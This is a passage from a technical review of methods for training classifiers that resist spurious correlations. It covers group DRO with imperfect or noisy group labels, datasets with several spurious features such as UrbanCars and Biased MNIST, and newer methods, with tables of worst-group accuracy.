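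On MultiNLI, the conflict is harder to escape. Zhou and colleagues split the four negation words into two sets, "nobody" and "nothing" in one and "no" and "never" in the other. Together with hypotheses that have no negation word, this gives nine clean groups. The imperfect partition has three:

- Group 1 has all the hypotheses without a negation word.
- Group 2 has 1,406 contradictions with "nobody" or "nothing", and 3,065 other hypotheses with "no" or "never".
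- Group 3 has 9,897 contradictions with "no" or "never", and 466 other hypotheses with "nobody" or "nothing".

For a third of the hypotheses with "nobody" or "nothing" to be contradictions, each example in group 3 would have to count about six times as much as one in group 2. For the same to be true of "no" and "never", it would have to count about a sixth as much, so no single pair of weights works for both sets of words.

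Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 77.9% with the clean groups to 69.7%. Ordinary training reached 70.8%, but that difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about two points. The drop was much smaller than on CelebA, even though the conflict is stricter, because the clean groups had improved accuracy much less.

### Groups based on dialect or clustering

The third dataset, FDCL18, has about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Its labels correlate with dialect. Of the training tweets in African American English, 60% are labelled abusive, compared with 18% of those in White-aligned English. The dataset does not record dialect, so Zhou and colleagues used a classifier to assign each tweet to one of four varieties of English. Even their clean partition, which has sixteen groups, one for each combination of dialect and class, therefore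 contains some errors.

For the imperfect partition, they grouped the tweets by dialect alone. A team with dialect labels that wanted to treat dialects equally might well do the same. But 60% of the tweets in African American English are abusive, and changing the weight of the whole group doesn't change that share, so it cannot weaken the link between the dialect and the abusive class. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 56.0% to 35.2%, about the same as the 34.3% from ordinary training.

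Sampling equally from the four dialects gave a worst-group accuracy of 26.1%, which was worse than doing nothing. Equal sampling raises the share of tweets in African American English from 12% to 25%, and most of these tweets are abusive, which may explain the drop.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the clean test groups for all three datasets. The last column is for group-conditional DRO, Zhou and colleagues' own method.

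| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, clean | Group DRO, imperfect | Equal sampling, clean | Equal sampling, imperfect | Group-conditional DRO, imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 86.8% | 44.2% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 75.3% |
| FDCL18 | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 55.4% | 26.1% | 48.4% |

They also tested automatically generated groups. They converted each tweet into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors, and used a standard clustering algorithm to form eight groups. Group DRO reached 32.8% with these groups, again no better than ordinary training. Clustering tweets by meaning need not separate the dialects or the classes, so there is little reason to expect it to isolate this correlation.

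### Weighting examples within a group

Group-conditional DRO gives each example two weights, one for its group and one for the example itself within the group. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the limits on these weights are

$$q(g)\le\frac{p_{\text{train}}(g)}{\alpha},\qquad \frac{1}{N}\le q(x,y\mid g)\le\frac{1}{\beta\,n_g}$$

where N is the number of training examples, n_g is the number in group g, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. The limit on the group weight is the same as in their capped version of group DRO. The limits on the example weights are what distinguish the method.

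The algorithm updates the group weights at every training step. It updates the example weights less often, usually once per pass through the data:

1. Sort the examples in each group by their current loss.
2. Multiply the weight of those with the highest loss by 1/β.
3. Multiply the weight of all the others by n_g/N, which is less than one.

The fraction of a group that gets the higher weight is β(N − n_g)/(N − βn_g). It is smaller for larger groups, where most examples are usually easy and few need the higher weight.

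On CelebA, β was 0.1. The formula selects 7.1% of the images in group 2, or about 3,640, and multiplies their weight by 10. It multiplies the weight of the others by 0.32. If the algorithm selected all 1,387 images of blond men, their share of the group's weight would rise from 2.7% to 27%.

Worst-group accuracy with the imperfect partitions rose to 82.9% on CelebA, 75.3% on MultiNLI and 48.4% on FDCL18. With the eight clusters of tweets, worst-group accuracy was 45.1%. The method appears to have worked as intended on MultiNLI, where Zhou and colleagues found that it gave more weight to hypotheses that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, while group DRO concentrated its weight on the large group without negation words.

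The gains came with lower average accuracy, which fell from 95.9% under ordinary training to 89.3% on CelebA, and from 79.7% to 72.0% on FDCL18. The algorithm cannot distinguish examples that have a high loss because they conflict with the spurious feature from those that are ambiguous or have the wrong class label. The results on FDCL18 also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

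The method also relied on clean group labels outside the training set. Zhou and colleagues chose the final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with the clean groups, and they set β lower for the imperfect partitions than for the clean ones. On FDCL18, they updated the example weights whenever worst-group accuracy on the validation data dropped, so the validation labels seem to have guided training as well. Someone with only the imperfect labels could not have made these choices.

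Group DRO did no better than ordinary training, even though it had the same help from clean validation data. This makes its failure more convincing, because better tuning would probably not have prevented it.

### Fifteen groupings of the same data

Alloula and colleagues object that the groups in Zhou and colleagues' example look unrealistic. The objection applies to the CelebA and MultiNLI partitions, which Zhou and colleagues designed to be adversarial, but less to the dialects and clusters, which people might use as groups in practice.

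Their own study starts from a real case, a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Researchers tried to fix this by resampling the data by sex, but it didn't work. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires were visible at different rates in men's and women's images, and that the model used these devices to predict disease. When the test data were balanced for the devices, the model did equally well for both sexes.

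Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, with the same proportions of class, A and S as in their divergence calculation.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute A | Other attribute S | Examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd digit | background colour | colour of the digit | 60,000 | small image network |
| CheXpert | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex | 3,225 | DenseNet-121 |
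| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | smiling | 12,500 | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of gender | mention of religion | 8,900 | BERT |

They tried fifteen groupings with two reweighting methods, group DRO and equal sampling. The groupings included each variable alone, combinations of variables, random groups, and (A, Y) groups with different amounts of label noise. They also tried twelve groupings with domain-independent learning, which trains a separate output layer for each group, and CFair, which trains the network to represent different groups in similar ways. Both change the model instead of reweighting the data. The experiments used three random seeds and a reported total of 306 trained models, although the two reweighting methods alone would need 360 to cover every combination.

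Models trained in the ordinary way learned the spurious attribute in all four datasets. On MNIST, their accuracy fell from 94.3% on validation data that contained the correlation to 69.8% on test data that did not. On CheXpert, it fell from 89.8% to 65.9%. Validation accuracy also differed between the two values of S, by 11.6 points on CheXpert. Someone who saw only this difference might well conclude that sex was the right attribute to balance.

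### Grouping by the attribute that shows the disparity

Balancing by S did not reduce the disparity. The table gives the lower of the test accuracies for S = 0 and S = 1, averaged over the four datasets and the two reweighting methods.

| Grouping | Lower accuracy across S |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| S | 69.4% |
| S and class | 69.9% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| A | 69.6% |
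| A and class | 77.9% |
| A, S and class | 79.2% |

Grouping by A and the class therefore worked better for the worse-off S group than grouping by S did, by as much as 21 points in individual comparisons. The correlation between A and the class had caused the disparity between the two S groups, and weakening it helped both.

Alloula and colleagues report that grouping by S reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, one for each combination of dataset and method. They report no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two experiments unaccounted for. They measured overall performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The best groupings raised AUC by more than 0.07, and the worst lowered it by up to 0.08 with the reweighting methods and 0.14 with CFair.

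The evidence that grouping by S fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The drop from 70.5% to 69.4% is well under one standard deviation, which was about 2.5 points for both. Random groups did as badly, so much of the drop probably comes from using the methods at all. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the methods are worse than ordinary training when the groups bring no benefit. They also tuned the settings for ordinary training and reused them for the other methods. This may have put group DRO at a disadvantage, because Sagawa and colleagues found that it often needs different settings.

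Grouping by A alone did not help the reweighting methods either, even though A is the spurious attribute. This agrees with the dialect experiment, since giving every example with the same value of A the same weight cannot change the class proportions within that value. Domain-independent learning instead trains each output layer on examples with only one value of A, so A cannot help the layer tell the classes apart. With groups based on A, this method raised the AUC on CheXpert by 0.07. The right grouping therefore depends on the method as well as on the bias.

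Adding groups made little difference unless the new groups separated aligned from conflicting examples. Splitting the (A, Y) groups at random left performance about the same. On CivilComments, replacing "mentions gender" with separate labels for men and for other genders had no significant effect. Grouping by S as well as A and the class should work best in theory, because it allows a fully unbiased distribution, but the average gain was only 1.3 points. On CheXpert, the rarest combinations have at most about forty images each, and giving so few examples more weight does not make them more varied.

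The correlation between divergence and performance also appeared in a version of MNIST where 77.5% of the examples were aligned instead of 87.5%.

Their design addresses the objection about unrealistic groups quite well, because all the groups except the random ones use variables that a team might have recorded. The data are still artificial, however, because the researchers selected examples to produce exact proportions, with two attributes of two values each and an S that is unrelated to the class. In a real dataset, the recorded attribute is often itself related to the class, so balancing on it might help.

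### Errors in the group labels

The experiments so far used accurate or nearly accurate labels that defined the wrong groups. Labeling errors when the groups are the right ones are a separate problem, and studies differ on how serious it is.

Alloula and colleagues corrupted between 1% and 50% of the (A, Y) labels while keeping the classes correct. Group DRO and equal sampling got worse once the noise exceeded 10%, but still did better than ordinary training. With 50% noise, the lower accuracy across S averaged 74.1%, about halfway between the 70.5% of ordinary training and the 77.9% with correct labels. The two methods that change the model were less reliable, and often did worse than ordinary training regardless of the noise level. The exception was domain-independent learning on CheXpert, which showed a similar pattern to the reweighting methods.

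Stromberg and colleagues (2024), in *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations*, were more pessimistic about last-layer retraining. This method trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only the last layer on data balanced by group, either by giving rare groups more weight or by discarding examples from common ones. Their theoretical analysis and experiments show that label noise harms both versions. With heavy noise, the results approach those of ordinary training.

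They propose an alternative, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), which trains the last layer without group labels. On several public datasets, RAD did better than the leading methods that use group labels when only 5% of those labels were wrong. RAD still depends on class labels and can fail when those contain errors.

### Why the studies disagree about noise

Much of the disagreement may come from how the errors arise. Alloula and colleagues describe the wrong labels as drawn from the training distribution, so mislabeled examples usually end up in one of the large groups and few end up in a rare one. With 10% noise, about 91% of the examples assigned to each rare group still belong there.

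Errors that flip the attribute do more damage. If 95% of waterbirds are on water and 5% of all background labels are wrong, half of the rare group (waterbirds labelled "land") is mislabelled. This is because the group contains as many mislabelled birds on water (5% of 95%) as correctly labelled birds on land (95% of 5%).

The next table compares the two kinds of error by the share of training weight that falls on conflicting examples when all labelled groups have equal weight. With correct labels, the share is 50%.

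| Noise level | Labels redrawn, 87.5% aligned | Attribute flipped, 87.5% aligned | Attribute flipped, 95% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 48% | 37% | 25% |
| 10% | 46% | 29% | 16% |
| 25% | 41% | 17% | 8% |
| 50% | 31% | 13% | 5% |

Flipping 10% of the attribute labels does slightly more damage than redrawing 50% of the group labels. Flipping 50% of the attribute labels removes all their information about the attribute, and reweighting then has no effect on the correlation. Redrawing 50% of the group labels leaves some information, partly because many redrawn labels happen to match the true group. In Alloula and colleagues' data, only about 30% of all the labels are wrong after half are redrawn.

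At the same rate of flipped labels, the conflicting examples also lose more weight when the spurious correlation is stronger, as when 95% of the data are aligned rather than 87.5%. The rare groups are then smaller, and flipped labels can move a larger number of aligned examples into them. Labels therefore have to be most accurate on the datasets with the strongest spurious correlations.

The studies also use different baselines. Alloula and colleagues compare training on noisy group labels with ordinary training, while Stromberg and colleagues compare it with RAD, a method that needs no group labels. At 5% noise, last-layer retraining could do worse than RAD and still do much better than ordinary training. Alloula and colleagues also judge the effect of noise mainly by the AUC over the whole test set, which can hide a large drop in one group that worst-group accuracy would show.

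### Labels that express uncertainty

Ghosal and Li developed their method of probabilistic group labels, PG-DRO, for ambiguous images such as birds with both land and water behind them. If a classifier gives a landbird's background a 60% chance of being water, the image counts as 0.6 of an example in the group "landbird on water" and 0.4 in "landbird on land". Training then minimises the worst of the group losses,

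$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Q_g(x_i)\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}$$

where Q̂_g(x_i) is the estimated probability that example i belongs to group g, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities over all examples. The last term gives small groups extra emphasis, with a strength set by C. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method becomes group DRO with the same extra term.

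The probabilities come from a classifier that Ghosal and Li trained to recognise the attribute on a small labelled set. To test whether the probabilities helped, they gave the same classifier's output to PG-DRO and group DRO, but group DRO used only the more likely group for each image. With a classifier trained on the full validation set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0% for group DRO and 91.0% for PG-DRO. On CelebA, it was 88.6% and 90.0%. Across ten such comparisons with different ways of training the classifier, PG-DRO's gain ranged from zero to three percentage points.

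Group DRO with the datasets' own labels also did slightly worse than PG-DRO, reaching 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. These differences are within about one standard deviation, so the probabilities seem about as good as the original labels on these two datasets. The difference was larger on CivilComments, where PG-DRO reached 73.6% and group DRO reached 69.1%.

These experiments provide little evidence about random errors, because Ghosal and Li did not corrupt any labels in them. Their classifier can assign intermediate probabilities to an ambiguous image, and PG-DRO then divides the image between two groups. When the classifier is confident but wrong, PG-DRO places almost the whole image in the wrong group, just as group DRO would. A human label recorded without a measure of uncertainty has the same limitation, unless someone first estimates how likely it is to be wrong.

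## Experiments with several spurious features, only some of them labelled

In most of the experiments so far, one spurious feature caused the failures, and the group labels varied in how well they captured it. Real images often contain several such features. A team may label the background correctly and balance its data across backgrounds without noticing that something else in the picture also predicts the class. To study this, researchers built datasets with two to seven spurious features and withheld the labels for some of them from the training method.

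### Balancing one of two features

Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced a dataset of this kind, UrbanCars, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each composite image shows a car in the centre, a background, and a smaller object on the right. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep. The background and the object are both spurious features, and each matches the class in 95% of the training images.

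The training set has 8,000 images, 4,000 from each class. If the background and the object vary independently within each class, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Images | Share of training data | Share after balancing on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the class | 7,220 | 90.25% | 47.5% |
| Only the object matches | 380 | 4.75% | 47.5% |
| Only the background matches | 380 | 4.75% | 2.5% |
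| Neither matches | 20 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Someone with labels only for the background would form four groups, one for each combination of class and background. Two of them have 3,800 images and the other two have 200. Giving the four groups equal weight makes each image with an unusual background count 19 times as much as each of the others. Before this reweighting, a rule based on either the background or the object would be right 95% of the time. Afterwards, the background rule is right only 50% of the time, so the background no longer predicts the class. The object rule is still right 95% of the time, because the object matches the class in 95% of every group.

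Balancing also concentrates weight on a few of the images where the object conflicts with the class. These 400 images carry 5% of the total weight before and after balancing, but afterwards 20 of them carry half of that share. A large network can memorise 20 images, so training may discourage reliance on the object less than the unchanged 5% suggests.

### Accuracy with one label or two

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on UrbanCars with several methods and averaged the results over six runs. Their test set contains all eight combinations of class, background and object in equal numbers. As a baseline, they used the accuracy a model would have if the groups were as common as in training. They then measured how far accuracy fell below this baseline when only the background conflicted with the class, when only the object did, and when both did. They did not rely on worst-group accuracy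 alone because it mostly reflects the images in which both features conflict with the class.

The experiments compared four methods that use labels. Group DRO and domain-independent learning work as described earlier. Subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. Last-layer retraining here used a balanced subsample of the training set. In the runs with one label, that label also had to be used to decide when to stop training.

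| Method | Labels used | Accuracy with training proportions | Drop, background conflicts | Drop, object conflicts | Drop, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Domain-independent | both | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
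| Domain-independent | background | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Domain-independent | object | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
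| Last-layer retraining | object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

The drops are in percentage points, and a negative number means that accuracy rose.

Every method reduced all three drops when it had labels for both features. When it had labels for only one, it reduced the drop for that feature but increased the drop for the other. For example, when group DRO had only the background labels, the drop for a conflicting background shrank from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the drop for a conflicting object grew from 11.2 to 26.9. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

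The published figures also give the accuracy for each combination of matching and conflicting features. Averaged over these combinations with equal weight, accuracy was 74.1% for ordinary training, 74.5% for group DRO with either label alone, and 84.1% for group DRO with both labels. Using group DRO with one label therefore changed which images the model misclassified, but barely changed its average accuracy.

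Even so, labelling only the background helped on the hardest images, where both features conflicted with the class. Accuracy on these images was 28.4% after ordinary training, 39.5% after group DRO with background labels and 69.5% after domain-independent learning with the same labels. But accuracy fell on images where only the unlabelled feature conflicted with the class.

When both labels are used, the smallest of the eight groups contain about ten images each, so subsampling leaves only about 80 images to train on. That is probably why overall accuracy fell to 71.1%.

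### Whether the unlabelled feature gained influence

The drop in accuracy for the unlabelled feature can grow even if the network relies on that feature no more than before. After ordinary training, the two features can compensate for each other. If a country car stands on a forest road with a fire hydrant beside it, the background favours the right answer and helps offset the misleading hydrant. Once training has removed the influence of the background, it no longer does so, and accuracy on such images can fall.

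Li and colleagues' figures can be used to check this. After ordinary training, replacing an object that matches the class with one that conflicts lowers accuracy by 12.8 points if the background matches the class, and by 53.9 points if the background conflicts. The average, 33.3 points, is the effect of the object when both kinds of background are equally common. The next table gives this average for the unlabelled feature after each method.

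| Method | Effect of the object, only the background labelled | Effect of the background, only the object labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (no labels) | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| Group DRO | 40.5 | 43.8 |
| Domain-independent | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Subsampling | 37.7 | 64.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 32.0 | 38.5 |

By this measure, the unlabelled feature gained influence under group DRO and subsampling, but not clearly under the other two methods, where much of the larger drop probably comes from the loss of compensation. The measure is rough because how much a change inside the network affects accuracy depends on how close a prediction was to the boundary between classes.

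The large increase under subsampling may occur because the network has far fewer examples from which to learn that the background can mislead. With only the object labelled, the method keeps about 800 images. The background conflicts with the class in about 40 of them, compared with 400 in the full dataset, although the proportion is the same.

### Methods that infer the missing labels

Li and colleagues tested several methods that work without group labels, some of which try to guess the missing labels. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples on which a deliberately biased first network does poorly. Just Train Twice (JTT) and EIIL use the errors or losses of a briefly trained first model. Spectral decoupling, which doesn't guess groups, penalises large outputs so that the network learns more than the most obvious features.

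| Method | Drop, background conflicts | Drop, object conflicts | Drop, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
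| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training the first model for two epochs (passes through the training data) instead of one reversed which feature JTT and EIIL corrected. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which the network learns the features. After one epoch, the first model's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of the validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The model's errors therefore came mainly from images with conflicting backgrounds after one epoch, and increasingly from images with conflicting objects after two.

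People who use JTT on Waterbirds usually train its first model for 40 to 60 epochs. On UrbanCars, training it for that long made JTT perform about as poorly as ordinary training. Li and colleagues also added a second biased network to Learning from Failure, hoping that each network would pick up a different feature. All three drops were then slightly larger than under ordinary training.

### Last Layer Ensemble

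Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, requires someone to name the spurious features but does not need labels for them. On UrbanCars, it has four steps:

1. Make two kinds of altered training images. One combines a car and an object from one class with a background from the other class. The other combines a car and a background from one class with an object from the other.
2. Train a shared network with three separate last layers, one for the original images, one for the images with swapped backgrounds and one for those with swapped objects.
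3. Train a further layer to recognise which of the three kinds an image is. Its training signal does not reach the shared network, which could otherwise learn to detect the spurious features for this purpose.
4. At test time, combine the outputs of the three last layers, giving more weight to the one whose kind of image the further layer considers more likely.

Class labels are enough to make the swaps. Since 95% of country cars have a country background, a background taken from a country-car image will usually conflict with an urban car.

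The last layers are separate because alterations aimed at different features can interfere with each other. In related tests on ImageNet, for instance, changing an image's texture made a watermark stand out more.

On UrbanCars, the method reduced the drop for images with two conflicting features from 69.2 points to 5.9, while accuracy with the training proportions stayed at 96.7%. When Li and colleagues trained only the last layers and left the shared network unchanged, the drop was still 43.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing what the shared network learned rather than from combining several last layers.

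These results show that reducing the influence of one feature need not increase that of another. But Li and colleagues knew that there were exactly two spurious features, and they had masks that showed where the car and the object were. They also chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data with labels for both features. The method has no alteration for a spurious feature that nobody has identified, so it would not protect against one.

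### Seven features, one label

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, had already tested a harder case. Their dataset, Biased MNIST, places a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. It has seven spurious features:

- the background colour
- the colour of the digit
- the position of the digit in the grid
- the distracting shapes in the other cells
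- the colour of those shapes
- the type of texture
- the colour of the texture

Each feature has ten possible values, one associated with each digit. In 70% of the training images, a given feature matches the digit shown, and in the rest it has one of the other nine values at random. In the test set, each feature matches the digit 10% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Each feature is a weaker clue than the spurious features in UrbanCars, but together they are a strong one. At least four of the seven match the digit in 87% of the training images. If a method removed one feature completely, at least four of the remaining six would still match in 74% of the images.

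Shrestha and colleagues trained a small image network with each method. They gave the methods that use labels the labels for one feature at a time, then averaged the results over all seven choices. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA with gender as the labelled attribute. The scores below are averages over all groups with equal weight, which they call unbiased accuracy.

| Method | Uses labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
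|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Upweighting small groups | yes | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| RUBi | yes | 87.2% | 38.9% |
| Learning not to Learn | yes | 79.2% | 40.6% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 77.8% | 56.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6% | 41.3% |

RUBi gives more weight to examples whose class is hard to predict from the labelled feature alone. Learning not to Learn trains the network so that the labelled feature is hard to recover from its internal representation. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation on which the same classifier works best in every group.

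Group DRO raised accuracy by eight points on CelebA but lowered it by almost 15 points on Biased MNIST. To see which features the models used, Shrestha and colleagues measured how much more accurate the models were on images where a feature matched the digit than on the rest. For group DRO, upweighting and RUBi, this difference was small when the feature was labelled and large when it was not, so the models still used the six unlabelled features.

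This comparison sets unlabelled features against labelled ones, not against the same features after ordinary training, so it does not show that the unlabelled features gained influence. Such a gain could explain why accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, but so could learning mostly from a fraction of the data. Balancing on one feature puts 90% of the training weight on the 30% of images in which that feature conflicts with the digit, and the other six features are as predictive in those images as before.

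Learning from Failure did much better on Biased MNIST than on UrbanCars, possibly because a biased first network can use many features in Biased MNIST at once. If so, the hardest images for that network would be those in which several features conflict with the digit, and giving them extra weight would weaken several correlations together. In UrbanCars, the first network initially learned mainly the background, so its mistakes provided little information about the object. On CelebA, however, Learning from Failure scored below ordinary training.

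### Labelling every feature

Shrestha and colleagues then gave the methods labels for more features. They started with the distracting shapes, which ordinary training exploited most, then added the texture and continued until all seven features were labelled. None of the methods that use labels did better than ordinary training at any stage. For all of them except upweighting and Learning not to Learn, accuracy fell as the number of labelled features rose.

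The difficulty is probably the number of groups. Shrestha and colleagues give this number as 10ⁿ for n labelled features, or ten million for seven features. But their groups also separate the ten digits, so the full count is 10ⁿ⁺¹, or 100 million for seven features. Most of these groups must be empty.

If a training set had 6,000 images of each digit, generated by the rules of Biased MNIST, only about 33,000 of the 100 million groups would contain any images. If each of these groups had the same weight, each feature would still match the digit in about 59% of the weighted data, compared with 70% before weighting and 10% in the test set. Labels for all seven features would make a clean partition possible in principle, but balancing the available images would not bring them close to the ideal distribution.

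Another problem with using so many groups is that many would contain a single image, so group DRO would concentrate on whichever images the network finds hardest. An unusually written digit could then receive as much weight as an image whose features are misleading.

The number of groups cannot fully explain group DRO's poor results, because it still did worse than ordinary training when only one feature was labelled. In that case there are only 100 groups, and in the example above even the small ones would have about 200 images each. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed a strong penalty on parameter size. Shrestha and colleagues included this penalty when they searched for the best settings using unbiased validation data, but it did not help on Biased MNIST.

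### From two groups to 133,328

Biased MNIST is artificial, so Shrestha and colleagues also used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The right way to group this data is not obvious. Some answers are much more common than others, certain objects tend to appear together, and the wording of a question can give away its answer. They tried four groupings, each in a separate run, and averaged the accuracies on common and rare answers. Ordinary training scored 44.8%.

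| Basis of the groups | Number of groups | Upweighting | Group DRO | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common or rare answer | 2 | 43.3% | 46.9% | 47.2% |
| Type of answer, such as a colour | 115 | 26.4% | 10.8% | 40.4% |
| The answer itself | 1,833 | 26.0% | 28.6% | 35.8% |
| Type of answer and main concept, such as colours of bags | 133,328 | 24.2% | 19.4% | 33.8% |

Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation did slightly better than ordinary training when there were two groups, but all three methods did worse when there were 115 or more. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind do not scale to many groups.

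Group DRO did worst with 115 groups, not with 133,328, so what the groups contain must matter as well as how many there are. The two-group version also had an advantage because it divided answers into common and rare in the same way as the score. Each figure comes from a single run, and Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings using a tenth of the data to save time. The large drops are convincing, but the two-point gains with two groups could be due to chance.

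### A feature that the network could not use

On Biased MNIST, accuracy differed by only 2.2 to 8.7 points between images in which the position of the digit matched the digit and the rest. Labelling position did not reduce this difference the way labelling the other features did. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that their network could not make much use of position. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, which makes it hard for them to represent where something is.

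To test this, they added CoordConv layers, which give the network the coordinates of each location. The difference rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. With the same training images and labels, a correlation that had been nearly harmless now affected predictions.

Whether a set of group labels is sufficient therefore depends on the model as well as the data. Leaving out the labels for position would have mattered little with the original network but a lot with the modified one. A team that checks its labels against one network may have to repeat the check if it switches to a network that can represent more features.

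### Watermarks and backgrounds

The UrbanCars (2023) and Biased MNIST (2021) experiments described above used convolutional networks. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested transformers, including the image model ViT-Large. They used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, and added watermarks that differed between classes. Unlike the objects in UrbanCars, the watermarks varied in size, colour and position.

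The first experiment compared models trained on different versions of the images and tested with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Models trained on objects without backgrounds did best overall. Training with natural backgrounds gave the worst results, while training with watermarks did less harm. Models trained with both features had an accuracy between those of models trained with only one, so the watermark seems to have reduced the models' reliance on the background.

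Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak spurious feature, such as the watermark, could make a model rely more on a strong one. That is plausible, but the experiment added a feature instead of removing one, so it tests the idea only indirectly.

Their method, MiMu, uses no group labels. It first trains a source model with an extra penalty on confident mistakes, on the theory that models tend to be overconfident when they rely on spurious features. A second model with the same structure then learns from both the true classes and the source model's outputs. During this training, the method hides a random 10% to 20% of the positions the second model can attend to, so that the model cannot always use the same part of the image. The method also keeps the remaining attention close to that of the source model.

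| Method | Random backgrounds | Random watermarks | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| JTT | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| EIIL | 76.8% | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| MiMu | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

MiMu improved accuracy in all three tests, while its accuracy on ordinary validation images stayed at about 98%. The source model alone achieved most of the improvement, with 79.5% accuracy on random backgrounds and 80.7% on random watermarks. Adding the second model raised accuracy on backgrounds by 0.7 points and lowered it on watermarks by 0.4, which is at most weak evidence of a trade-off.

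JTT improved slightly on both features here, whereas on UrbanCars it had improved on one at the expense of the other. Each test set has 4,185 images, so JTT gave only about ten more correct answers with random backgrounds and 25 more with random watermarks. Because JTT barely changed the model in this experiment, the two results conflict only weakly, and this one provides little evidence about what would happen to the second feature if a method strongly suppressed the first.

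### Correcting features inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also used UrbanCars to study how the influence of a background or object spreads through a trained network. They made a copy of each image with one of these features removed or replaced, and ran both versions through the network. One layer at a time, they replaced the original image's internal values at the feature's location with those from the altered version.

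In early layers, this substitution largely undid the feature's effect on the prediction. In later layers, it often had little effect because the information had spread to other locations. On UrbanCars, the substitution lost most of its effect and did not regain it in later layers in 86% of the cases analysed with a ResNet-50 and 89% with the transformer ViT-B/16. This typically happened about two thirds of the way through the network. A correction confined to the feature's location therefore has to be applied before the information spreads.

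Their method, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer for each image and replaces the internal values at the feature's location with values reconstructed from the surroundings. The table gives the results on UrbanCars, averaged over the two networks, with worst-group accuracy measured on all eight groups.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 47.7% |
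| JTT | 93.5% | 65.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.1% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 94.2% | 72.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 94.6% | 77.3% |

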